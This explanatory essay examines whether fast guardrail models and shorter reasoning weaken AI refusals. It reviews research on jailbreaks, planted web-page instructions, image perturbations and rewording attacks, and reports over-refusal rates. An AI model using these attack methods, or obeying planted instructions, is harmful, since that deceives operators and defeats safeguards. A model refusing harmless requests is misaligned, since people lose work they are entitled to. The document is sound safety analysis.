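The vendors say their models lose little or no accuracy at this speed. TypeSafe claims "similar levels of intelligence" to language models on quick judgments. Microsoft claims its model was the most accurate of those it compared across 36 benchmarks, with nearly 150,000 questions kept out of training, though Smith notes that independent validation is still limited. These claims are about classification in general, not about how often such models miss harmful requests or planted instructions, which outside testers have started to examine.

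TypeSafe also says that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in the narrow sense that Jev can't invent a fifth option when given four. Karo and ToxSec (2026) warn in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security* that it can still pick the wrong option with high confidence. A filter that must either block a command or let it run can only make mistakes by picking the wrong option.

### Where the threshold goes

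A decision model changes who sets the refusal threshold. When a chat model declines a request, its threshold is buried in its training. A decision model reports a probability of harm, $p$, and the operator writes the rule for acting on it. Suppose that letting a harmful action through is $R$ times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Allowing the action then has an expected cost of $pR$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the operator should block whenever

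$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If $R$ is 99, the operator should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Leaving the threshold at 50% looks neutral, but it amounts to setting $R$ to 1.

The rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated, and at $R=99$ they have to be calibrated near zero. If a model assigns a 0.5% probability of harm to a group of commands of which 2% are harmful, the whole group gets through. A model could have this fault and still be well calibrated on average. Vercel, a web hosting company that sells access to Jev, advises developers in *TypeSafe AI's Jev now available on AI Gateway* to calibrate Jev's probabilities against labeled examples from their own work. Rare harms require many examples, since 1,000 commands with a true risk of 1% will contain only about ten harmful ones.

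### Who has switched

Developers took up Jev quickly. Nearly 13% of paid teams on Vercel's AI Gateway, which offers models from many companies, used Jev within 24 hours of its arrival, according to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*. That was twice the first-day share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and more than six times the share for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Firerun's *Netlify's AI Gateway Gets a Model Built to Decide, Not Chat* (2026) reports that Netlify, a rival host, added Jev a day after Vercel did.

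These figures count teams that used the model at all, and a team can try a cheap new product for an afternoon without committing to it. Vercel says the next test is "whether that early adoption lasts".

SnipVote's *Jev is Vercel’s fastest-adopted AI model ever* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries of a TechCrunch article from 16 October, reports that 35% of paid teams had adopted Jev after two weeks. One summary adds that Vercel had replaced GPT-6 Luna with Jev in its own safeguards, to filter harmful commands.

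Vercel's launch post and changelog entry do not confirm this. Both suggest using Jev for guardrails and for scoring risk before an action, but neither mentions a filter of Vercel's own. They date from mid-September, a month before the TechCrunch article, so the company may have made the change later.

Even if the report is right, we can't tell from it whether the filter got worse. Luna may have been answering with little or no reasoning, in which case the switch removed hardly any deliberation. To compare the filters, we would need both error rates for each, measured on the same commands.

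OpenAI's customers describe similar uses. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has AI agents that repair faults by running commands, and it uses the Decisions API to score the risk of each command before the agent runs it. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a Datadog engineer says that the service was 40 times as fast as the available frontier models, with "comparable accuracy". The speed figure compares the times within which 95% of calls finish (the 95th percentile).

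He gives no error rates, and the other testimonials are no more precise. Box, a document-storage company, tested sending insurance certificates to the right next step and found the same accuracy at about five times the speed, but it used only 30 certificates. Even a perfect score on 30 cases is compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%.

Voice products leave models the least time to reason. Speak, a language-learning company, connected the Decisions API to GPT-Live, OpenAI's system for live conversation, and reports that the time to the next action in a lesson fell from 1.4 seconds to 0.13. At 50 tokens a second, a model could write 70 reasoning tokens in the longer interval and six in the shorter. Choosing the next exercise needs little reasoning, but a learner can also say something alarming during a lesson, and a system that must respond within a fraction of a second has to recognise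 that immediately or pass it to a slower system.

### When a fast check is the safer one

People using these products don't want to wait two minutes for a simple answer, and if they abandon a slow tool, it can't protect them. A fast check can also run in places where a slow one can't.

Delays add up when an agent works through a task step by step. In Microsoft's example, an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 decisions adds two seconds. Written reasoning causes much longer delays. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a job and a careful check takes 30 seconds, enough for 1,500 reasoning tokens. Checking every action would add 100 minutes. If each check took 280 milliseconds, the upper end of what the customer-service company Sierra reports for 95% of its calls to OpenAI's service, the checks would add less than a minute.

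Few operators would accept the 100 minutes. If they can spare only five, they can run ten careful checks, and ten checks placed at random would catch 5% of the dangerous actions even if each check were perfect. A fast check that catches only 70% of the dangerous actions it examines would still do better, because it can examine every action. Operators can also improve on random placement by sending suspicious actions to the careful check. The Datadog engineer gives a practical example of the case for speed, a service fast enough to run as a step in a repair, where everything else has to wait for it.

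The argument holds when a fast check is added where there was none. It fails when the fast check replaces a more careful one that already ran on everything, because coverage stays the same and only the quality of the judgment can change. The reported switch at Vercel would be a replacement, while Datadog's seems closer to an addition.

Adding a check can do harm if people then relax other controls. Karo and ToxSec recommend using Jev as a cheap sensor for suspicious actions, but insist that it is no substitute for authorization, the fixed rules about what an agent may do. A rule that stops an agent from deleting a database works even if an attacker words the request so that a model would score it as safe.

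A company can also put more safety training into the fast model itself. In diffusion model terms, this training could raise the drift rate, so that the AI model gets better evidence from a single reading. A fast new model could then judge requests better than a slow old one. But the training could instead only move the starting point towards refusal.

### Has any company knowingly traded safety for speed?

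No public document appears to show a company accepting worse safety in return for lower latency. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a company has little reason to publish such a decision and may never have measured the loss in safety. Products usually get faster when a new model replaces an old one, which makes the effect of speed hard to separate from the other differences between the models.

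When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's router, free and Go users lost all its functions, including the one that sent conversations showing signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI justified the change by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks.

If the comparison was with earlier fast models, it shows that ordinary conversations became safer. To find out whether someone in distress was as well served by Instant as by the model that would previously have taken over, OpenAI would still have to compare those two models on the conversations that the router used to redirect.

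## Do models refuse more accurately when they reason longer?

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) proposes more deliberation as a remedy for bad refusals. It attributes models' mistakes to having to respond instantly, with no time to work through a borderline request, and to having to guess the safety rules from large sets of labelled examples. Under OpenAI's method, a model instead learns the text of the rules and reasons about them before it answers.

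### Teaching a model the rules

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. For each request, it puts the relevant safety rules into the system prompt and has the model reason and answer. A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the bad ones. Nobody has to write or label the reasoning by hand. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The reasoning still refers to the deleted rules, so the model has to learn them to reproduce it. Finally, in a round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the second model rewards answers that follow the rules.

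Under older methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, developers used written rules only to produce training labels, and the model never saw them. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version of OpenAI's approach. It sorts harmful instructions into eight categories, pairs each instruction with a written policy, and has DeepSeek-R1 reason about some 41,000 of these pairs.

In OpenAI's main example, a user wrote a request in a simple letter-swapping cipher and told the model not to print the decoded message. o1 decoded the text in its reasoning and found a question about taking payments that the police couldn't trace. It noted the attempt to trick it, went through the policy on illicit behaviour and refused. The theory predicts a sudden gain from reasoning on encoded requests like this one.

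OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It measured wrongful compliance with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests combined with known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around safety training), and over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests. It reported that o1 improved on both, which shifting the refusal threshold alone couldn't achieve.

But o1 had also learned the rules in a way the other models had not. That training may improve its judgment even when it has little time, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra time contributed. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi notes that o1 did somewhat better with more computation, but also that people had designed these jailbreaks for models without such training. thezvi also likens the method to telling someone to slow down and work out how to comply with a manual of regulations,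 which is good advice as long as the manual is right.

### The same model at higher effort

A month later, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reasoning time alone in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They asked two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, for different amounts of reasoning and recorded how much computation each model actually used. They did not train the models against the attacks and, except with images, gave them no special warnings. They also varied how hard the attacker tried, for example by allowing the attacker longer prompts or more attempts.

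The simplest tests were maths problems. The prompt told the model to ignore a marked stretch of text, where the attacker could write almost anything to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. One attack filled this text with examples of the wrong behaviour. For any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

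In a more realistic test, the model received a question and a web page that contained the answer along with planted instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. The rate also approached zero when the instructions were in the last of a series of web results, a setup close to what a browsing agent might encounter.

In the toughest attack, the attacker adjusted the numbers that represent words inside the model until the wrong answer became likely. Ordinary customers don't have the access this requires. More reasoning helped the model resist in nearly every task, but an attacker who could adjust enough of these numbers without limit succeeded almost every time.

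On StrongREJECT, the researchers combined 60 harmful requests with 35 jailbreaks and averaged the worst 10% of responses to each request. This score, which covers only harmful requests, improved almost steadily as computation increased.

Attacks sometimes became more successful when models reasoned a little more, then failed when they reasoned a lot more. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, the attack failed on models that hardly reasoned, probably because they couldn't carry out the instruction. A hurried model may also be safe from an encoded request only because it can't decode the request. That protection disappears as models get better at doing such tasks quickly.

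The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, in four areas: erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. An attempt was roughly half as likely to succeed at the highest level (about 4%) as at the lowest (about 9%). With 20 successes per level, that gap is only about twice its standard error, and the middle levels are indistinguishable.

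When the researchers tried each successful prompt at the other effort levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of effort, because the prompts tried at the lowest level had all worked at higher levels, while those tried at the highest had previously worked only at lower ones.

The human attackers didn't test harmless requests, so we can't tell whether, at high effort, o1-preview got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more. Suppose it refused 5% of harmless requests at the lowest effort level. If its ability to distinguish the two ($d'$) stayed the same and only its refusal threshold moved, the shift that reduced successful attacks would also raise that rate to about 10%.

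Attackers can also make models reason less. Human testers found a prompt that did this, and it made an attack with 64 examples more effective, especially against o1-mini. Operators can watch for unusually short reasoning. But at all but the lowest effort level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where models reasoned longest, measured by computation, than in typical cases. A confusing case could cause both the long reasoning and the mistake, so this doesn't mean that cutting the reasoning short would have helped.

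### Ambiguous rules

More reasoning did not help when it was unclear what the rules forbade. When Zaremba and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in the past tense, the success rate of the many-example attack rose from under 5% to as much as 25%, and extra reasoning didn't lower it. One of these requests asked how people had plagiarised academic work in previous years without being caught. The model listed common methods, such as copying text without attribution. An automated grader counted this as helping with wrongdoing, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

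The researchers also let an automated attacker reword harmful requests freely. At every level of effort, it needed only a few attempts to get a response that the grader counted as harmful. Early on, it usually removed any sign of bad intent, for example by turning a request about hiding a dangerous plan into one for an educational comparison of privacy tools.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the models' rules rather than a failure of robustness. That seems fair for the plagiarism answer. It is less reassuring when the reworded request still gets the attacker something useful, because the model has then helped the attacker while following its rules. As with the question about cleaning products, the wording doesn't show whether the person asking is cautious or dangerous, so more reasoning time cannot reduce these errors.

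According to the researchers, a model can respond safely to an attack only if it can separate instructions from data, safety rules exist, it knows those rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They claim that extra reasoning helps only with the last of these. They compare the model to a judge, who decides better with more time but can't fix a badly written law.

### What the extra time has to work with

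Models were also vulnerable to attacks that use altered images. A change to a photograph that people hardly notice can make a model misidentify what is in it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1, and still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest reasoning effort shown.

Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, suggests an explanation, which is that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. A model that misreads an altered image can't follow its instructions about that image, however long it reasons. The researchers therefore expected a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the models that already resist attacks best gain the most from extra computation.

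The researchers tested this on three related image-and-text models. One had no training on altered images, one had light training and one had heavy training. An attacker with access to the model's internals changed a picture step by step until the model gave a wrong answer, such as "cube" for a football. To defend the model, they added a sentence describing the object correctly, told the model to trust the text over the picture, and repeated the sentence up to five times.

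When the attacker could make large alterations, five repetitions raised the average number of steps it needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model, from 6.7 to 9.2 for the lightly trained one and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the heavily trained one. With smaller alterations, the lightly trained model's average rose more, from 18.8 to 27.2. Repetition is an odd kind of deliberation, since the repeated sentence is input and the model writes no reasoning.

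Another test measured how accurately the three models identified objects in 200 altered photographs, with and without actual step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained model, from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 38% to 44.5% for the untrained one. McDonald and colleagues count only the first two gains as statistically significant. However, the second gain exceeds the third by only six photographs out of 200, so this test alone is weak support for their hypothesis.

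The researchers' result for a dedicated reasoning model, a version of InternVL 3.5, is more convincing. Thousands of reasoning tokens made the model significantly more robust only after they had retrained the part that processes images. One altered photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a distinctive snout. The retrained model's reasoning included 28 mentions of the snout, and its answer was correct. The original model's reasoning included four mentions and ended with the false conclusion that the snout was absent, which led to a wrong answer.

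The drift-diffusion model predicts a similar pattern. Quadrupling a deadline doubles sensitivity ($d'$), which raises a poor decider's only from 0.2 to 0.4 but a good one's from 1.5 to 3. Shortening the deadline would therefore also reduce a well-trained model's sensitivity more than a poorly trained one's. However, McDonald and colleagues tested image recognition and instruction-following, so whether refusals follow the same pattern remains open.

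### Models that were safest without reasoning

A month after the o1 experiments, *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported results that seem to contradict them. It tested six open models from the DeepSeek-R1 family on 310 plainly harmful requests and 250 jailbreaks. DeepSeek had made these models by training existing Qwen and Llama models to reason at length.

The researchers tested the models with normal reasoning and under three other conditions. In the first, they gave the model an empty reasoning section, so it had to answer at once. In the second, they started the reasoning with a stock sentence saying that the question needed little thought. In the third, they kept the model reasoning by removing its end-of-reasoning marker, stopping after ten removals or 10,000 tokens of reasoning. For two of the six models, the table gives the percentage of responses that an automated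 checker judged safe.

| Model and requests | No reasoning | Stock sentence | Normal | Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, plainly harmful | 99.7 | 94.2 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| R1-7B, jailbreaks | 89.2 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 52.0 |
| R1-70B, plainly harmful | 99.7 | 99.7 | 55.3 | 86.9 |
| R1-70B, jailbreaks | 98.8 | 94.8 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

Responses were safest with no reasoning. But extended reasoning was safer than normal reasoning for all six models and both sets of requests. The average gain was 20 percentage points on plainly harmful requests and 5 on jailbreaks, which fits the idea that extra time helps less when a request is disguised.

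The checker judged the reasoning and the answer together, which makes normal reasoning look less safe than it was for users who see only the answer. In a breakdown across the R1 family, both parts were safe in 41.1% of responses to plainly harmful requests, and only the answer was safe in another 22.4%. Counting only answers raises the safe share to about 64%, which is still far below 99.7%, so the scoring explains only part of the gap.

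A bigger problem is that the tests included no harmless requests, so the near-perfect scores without reasoning could reflect good judgment, a very low threshold for refusing, or a model that doesn't work properly when its reasoning section is empty.

Older safety training may also play a part. When Jiang and colleagues compared R1-70B with the Llama model it came from, on 350 cases that had produced unsafe responses, the Llama model was safer. Learning to reason at length seems to have weakened the effect of R1-70B's earlier safety training, and skipping the reasoning may restore some of it. This explanation fits the smallest model less well. It came from a maths model that presumably had little safety training, yet 95.2% of its responses to plainly harmful requests were safe when it didn't reason.

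What a model has learned to reason about probably matters as much as how long it reasons. OpenAI trained o1 to use part of its reasoning to consider safety rules. A model that has mainly learned to solve problems may use extra tokens to solve the problem posed by a harmful request.

Jiang and colleagues tried to teach models safer reasoning with 40,000 examples in which both the reasoning and the answer were safe. For R1-7B, this raised the share of safe responses to plainly harmful requests from 36.4% to 53.4% and left a coding score almost unchanged. Training on short, safe answers from GPT-3.5 raised the share to 95.2%, but the coding score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

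Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also resisted attacks better with longer reasoning, as long as the reasoning stayed hidden from the attacker. But the Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues tested gave more unsafe answers with thinking on, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found no consistent benefit.

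Much of this disagreement may come from what the studies compared. Zaremba and Wu and their colleagues compared less reasoning with more, whereas the Qwen3 test compared thinking off with thinking on. SafeChain made both comparisons on the same models and found effects in both directions. If this pattern holds more widely, a company can't use the effect of reducing reasoning to predict the effect of switching it off. A low effort setting could even be less safe than both instant answers and long reasoning.

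### Current models

For frontier models released in 2026, the headline safety results mostly compare a new model with an older one. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on difficult prompts from real use and human attackers, Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals. Astra therefore seems better at recognising harm, not just more likely to refuse.

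In cybersecurity-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This could reflect a shift in the refusal threshold, better judgment or some of each. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 had high rates of safe responses and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

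Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports similar results for that model, a predecessor of Gemini 4. In automated tests, it scored better on safety than Gemini 3.0 Pro and made few unjustified refusals.

The table sets these results beside the experiments that changed only the amount of reasoning.

| Comparison | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Different models** | | |
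| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | Better | Better |
| Sonnet 5 against Sonnet 4.6, cyber coding | Better | Worse |
| Mythos 5.1 against recent Claude models | Somewhat worse | Few refusals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against Gemini 3.0 Pro | Better | Few refusals |
| **Same model** | | |
| o1-preview, more effort (Zaremba and colleagues) | Better, except under ambiguous rules | Not tested |
| R1 family, extended against normal reasoning (Jiang and colleagues) | Better | Not tested |
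| R1 family, normal reasoning against none (Jiang and colleagues) | Worse | Not tested |
| Qwen3, thinking on against off (Latif and colleagues) | Worse | Not tested |
| Four models, thinking on against off (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*) | No consistent gain on both | No consistent gain on both |

Only Astra reduced both kinds of error, but it differs from its predecessor in far more than how long it reasons. The comparisons do show that developers can improve refusals, perhaps by enough to make up for some loss of deliberation.

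Some gains don't need reasoning. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 handled harmful requests. Such instructions add only input tokens, so they cause little delay. But Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiments suggest that much of such a gain may come from models refusing more readily.

The missing experiment would send a model the same harmful and harmless requests at each effort setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for the model, lists five such settings, from "low" to "max", so a tester could run it there. But good models make few mistakes, which makes differences between settings hard to detect. Suppose a model wrongly complies with 2% of harmful requests at low effort and 1% at high effort. A tester who used a fresh set of requests for each setting would need about 2,300 harmful ones per setting for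 an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a similar number of harmless ones to detect the same change in over-refusal. On a benchmark of 310 requests, the two settings would differ by about three answers.

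## At what point does a reasoning model decide to refuse?

In the drift-diffusion model, a decision-maker commits to a choice once it has accumulated enough evidence. If a language model decided whether to refuse in this way, the outcome would still be uncertain partway through its reasoning, especially on ambiguous requests. Researchers can check this on open models, because they can read a model's internal state at every token, stop its reasoning anywhere and rerun it from that point.

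### Predicting the outcome from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Narutatsu Ri, Abhishek Panigrahi and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University ran a large check of this kind on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless ones, many of which look suspicious. Four guard models (separate classifiers that check text for harm) voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

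A model's internal state at a given token is a long list of numbers from which it computes what to write next. Ri and colleagues took the state at the first reasoning token, when the model had read the whole prompt but written almost nothing. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from that state whether the final answer would be a refusal.

On prompts held out of its training, the classifier had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random prompt the model went on to refuse than to a random one it went on to answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For yes-or-no predictions, the classifier's accuracy was 76% to 88%, averaged over refusals and compliances. A second classifier, given only the first word of the reasoning, did little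 better than chance, so the information was in the model's internal state and not in the wording.

The classifier predicts what the model will do, and on these prompts the model often did the wrong thing. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% and refused 44.9%. Those rates give a $d'$ of about 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B, and the other two models have values of about 0.3 and 0.4. All four could barely distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, partly because Ri and colleagues chose to leave out easier benchmarks on which some of the models hardly ever fail.

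A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the reasoning model has already decided. In the drift-diffusion model, anyone who knew the drift rate could predict the answer to an obvious case before the decider had weighed any evidence. Similarly, the first-token state might record how suspicious the request looks before the reasoning model has decided whether to refuse. Researchers have to interfere with the reasoning to find out which is happening.

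### Cutting the reasoning short

For each prompt, Ri and colleagues had the model write eight separate reasoning traces. They cut each trace off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length and had the model answer eight times from each shortened version. If $q$ is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, their disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree, and averages 0.875 if every answer is a coin toss. In all four models, the average was below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning, and it fell further as the traces got longer. The average would be 0.2 if about 23% of the shortened traces left the answer to a coin toss and the rest determined it completely.

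Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome is mostly set within the first fifth of the reasoning and rarely changes after that. Their measurement supports a slightly weaker claim, because eight answers from one shortened trace can agree with each other and still differ from the answer the full trace would have produced. A diffusion process would behave this way, since its running total is always on one side or the other, and a decider stopped at that moment would give the same answer every time.

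Switching thinking off is a better test. Ri and colleagues collected 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same verdict. Changing up to 30% of verdicts is not trivial, but the changes didn't improve the models' judgment overall. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi comply more with harmful and harmless prompts alike, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. Forcing the models to keep thinking past their natural stopping point made little further difference, whereas similar treatment had made the R1 models in *SafeChain* safer.

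A reasoning trace can make the decision look more open than it is. Three frontier models labelled every sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. Ri and colleagues then cut each trace just before and just after a switch and sampled 100 answers from each version. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the answers, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers were already going one way. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the new sentences suggested, so written argument can change these models' decisions, but it rarely does.

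Ri and colleagues tested nine existing safety methods, some of which add reminders to the reasoning while others retrain the model. No method reduced both compliance with harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones in any of the four models, which the paper describes as a shift along a tradeoff. But some methods improved $d'$, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of prompt. One kind of retraining cut Olmo's compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 17.7% but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 49.9%. Its $d'$ rose from about 0.3 to 0.9, so the model became better at telling harmful and harmless prompts apart as well as much readier to refuse.

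### When the reasoning does decide

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the reasoning text does influence the outcome. They sampled five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each trace, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For each prompt, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 answers, and again among answers that shared a trace. An even split between refusal and full compliance gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

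| Model | Average spread, same prompt | Average spread, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall comes from the way the spread is calculated. Suppose that one answer in 25 differs from the rest by pure chance. The spread over all 25 is then 0.20, but only one of the five traces shows any spread, so the average within traces is 0.08 even though the trace had no effect on the answer. This could explain all of Qwen3-8B's modest fall, but GPT-OSS-20B's fall is far too large for this to be the only cause.

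One user asked for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. GPT-OSS-20B produced five reasoning traces for this prompt and answered repeatedly from each. It wrote the post almost every time from two of the traces and refused every time from the other three. The prompt was the same, so the difference came from the reasoning.

These results are compatible with the early predictions. The answer nearly always follows from the reasoning before it, but the prompt largely determines what kind of reasoning the model writes, so for most prompts the model would reach the same conclusion each time it reasoned afresh. GPT-OSS-20B is the clearest case. With only the prompt fixed, its spread is 0.045, which would result if 9% of prompts were even toss-ups and the outcome of every other prompt were settled. No classifier could predict the toss-ups well from the model's state before the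 reasoning, because that state is nearly the same whether the model goes on to refuse or comply.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for the moment at which the outcome settles. In two of the models, they chose 32 prompts on which different traces led to opposite results, and had the model redo the rest of its reasoning ten times from the end of each sentence. Unlike answers from a shortened trace, this allows a fair test of the diffusion model. For a request with no drift either way and a fixed deadline $T$, the share of the variance in the outcome that should remain unresolved at time $t$ is

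$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

A fifth of the way through, 87% should remain. At the halfway point it should be 67%, and at four fifths, 41%.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by contrast, the spread dropped sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. Openings with almost the same meaning could lead to opposite results. On one request for help with identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 after an opening that treated the crime as a puzzle for the model to work out, and 0.00 after one that noted that someone was asking about it. The same openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from the same teacher model.

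In GPT-OSS-20B the spread shrank gradually over the whole trace, much more like a diffusion process. OpenAI trained this model, like o1, to reason about its safety rules, whereas the DeepSeek models learned by imitating another model's traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't function as it, though the models also differ in size. The 32 prompts were exceptional, so gradual decisions could be rare even in GPT-OSS-20B.

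*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score, computed from models' internal states, as they reasoned about harmful requests. The score rose gradually and levelled off, which looks like evidence building up to a threshold. But in models with poor safety records, it then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Phi and a thinking version of Qwen3 showed little or no drop.

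Ri and colleagues compared the internal states that led to refusals with those that led to compliance. The two groups were well separated at the first token, closer together in the middle and further apart again at the end. This pattern appeared in all nine models tested, including the larger Qwen3-32B. A plausible way to reconcile the two findings is that the refusal score rises during reasoning on nearly all harmful requests, including those the model ends up answering. States in the middle of a trace also reflect the topic the model is writing about, which would blur the difference between the groups even if the model was not reconsidering its decision.

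### Recognising harm without refusing

If a model can carry a strong refusal signal for most of its reasoning and then comply, recognising harm must be partly separate from acting on it. The most direct evidence for this comes from models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. An operator can speed these models up by running fewer loops.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, measured how running fewer loops affects safety. Their main measure is the refusal gap, the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. The table gives their results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally runs four loops, along with $d'$, calculated from the two refusal rates.

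| Loops | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Refusal gap | $d'$ | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 0.827 | 2.8 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 0.785 | 2.5 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 0.644 | 2.1 | 69.2% |
| 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 0.133 | 0.4 | 30.8% |

After a single loop, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.967 compared with 0.986 after four loops. The model retained 96% of its above-chance harm detection but only 16% of its refusal gap.

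The 16% figure comes from little data. With one loop, the model did so little computation that much of its output was broken, and only 98 of 260 harmful prompts and 75 of 200 harmless ones remained after Azizi and colleagues filtered it. Two loops give a more reliable comparison, since over 99% of the answers to harmful prompts passed the filter. With two loops, the model kept all of its harm detection, 89% of its maths accuracy and 78% of its refusal gap, while the rate at which it gave real help with harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. A larger model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, still wrote coherently at one loop, and its rate of harmful help rose from 3.5% to 34.4%.

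Azizi and colleagues also checked this without generating text, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to a complying sentence and a refusing one. The check confirmed the shift towards compliance in both 1.4B models but showed none in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

The $d'$ column contains a warning about how to test the theory. If every loop supplied independent evidence, $d'$ should follow the square root of the number of loops, which predicts 2.4 at three loops and 2.0 at two. The measured values of 2.5 and 2.1 are remarkably close. Yet the internal signal of harm had hardly changed, so lack of evidence can't explain the fall. A curve of refusals against deliberation can fit the diffusion model even when the model has all the evidence it needs and fails at a later step. (At one loop the fit breaks down anyway, with 0.4 against a predicted 1.4.)

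This pattern may be specific to looped models. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, it kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its maths accuracy. The looped models also did not compensate by running longer on harmful prompts. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones when its own stopping rule was at the quickest setting.

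Ordinary models, however, represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found one direction in GPT-OSS's internal state that tracks harmfulness and another that tracks refusal. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16. Harmful and harmless prompts were 5 standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction, far more than one would expect from GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, though Ri and colleagues used different prompts.

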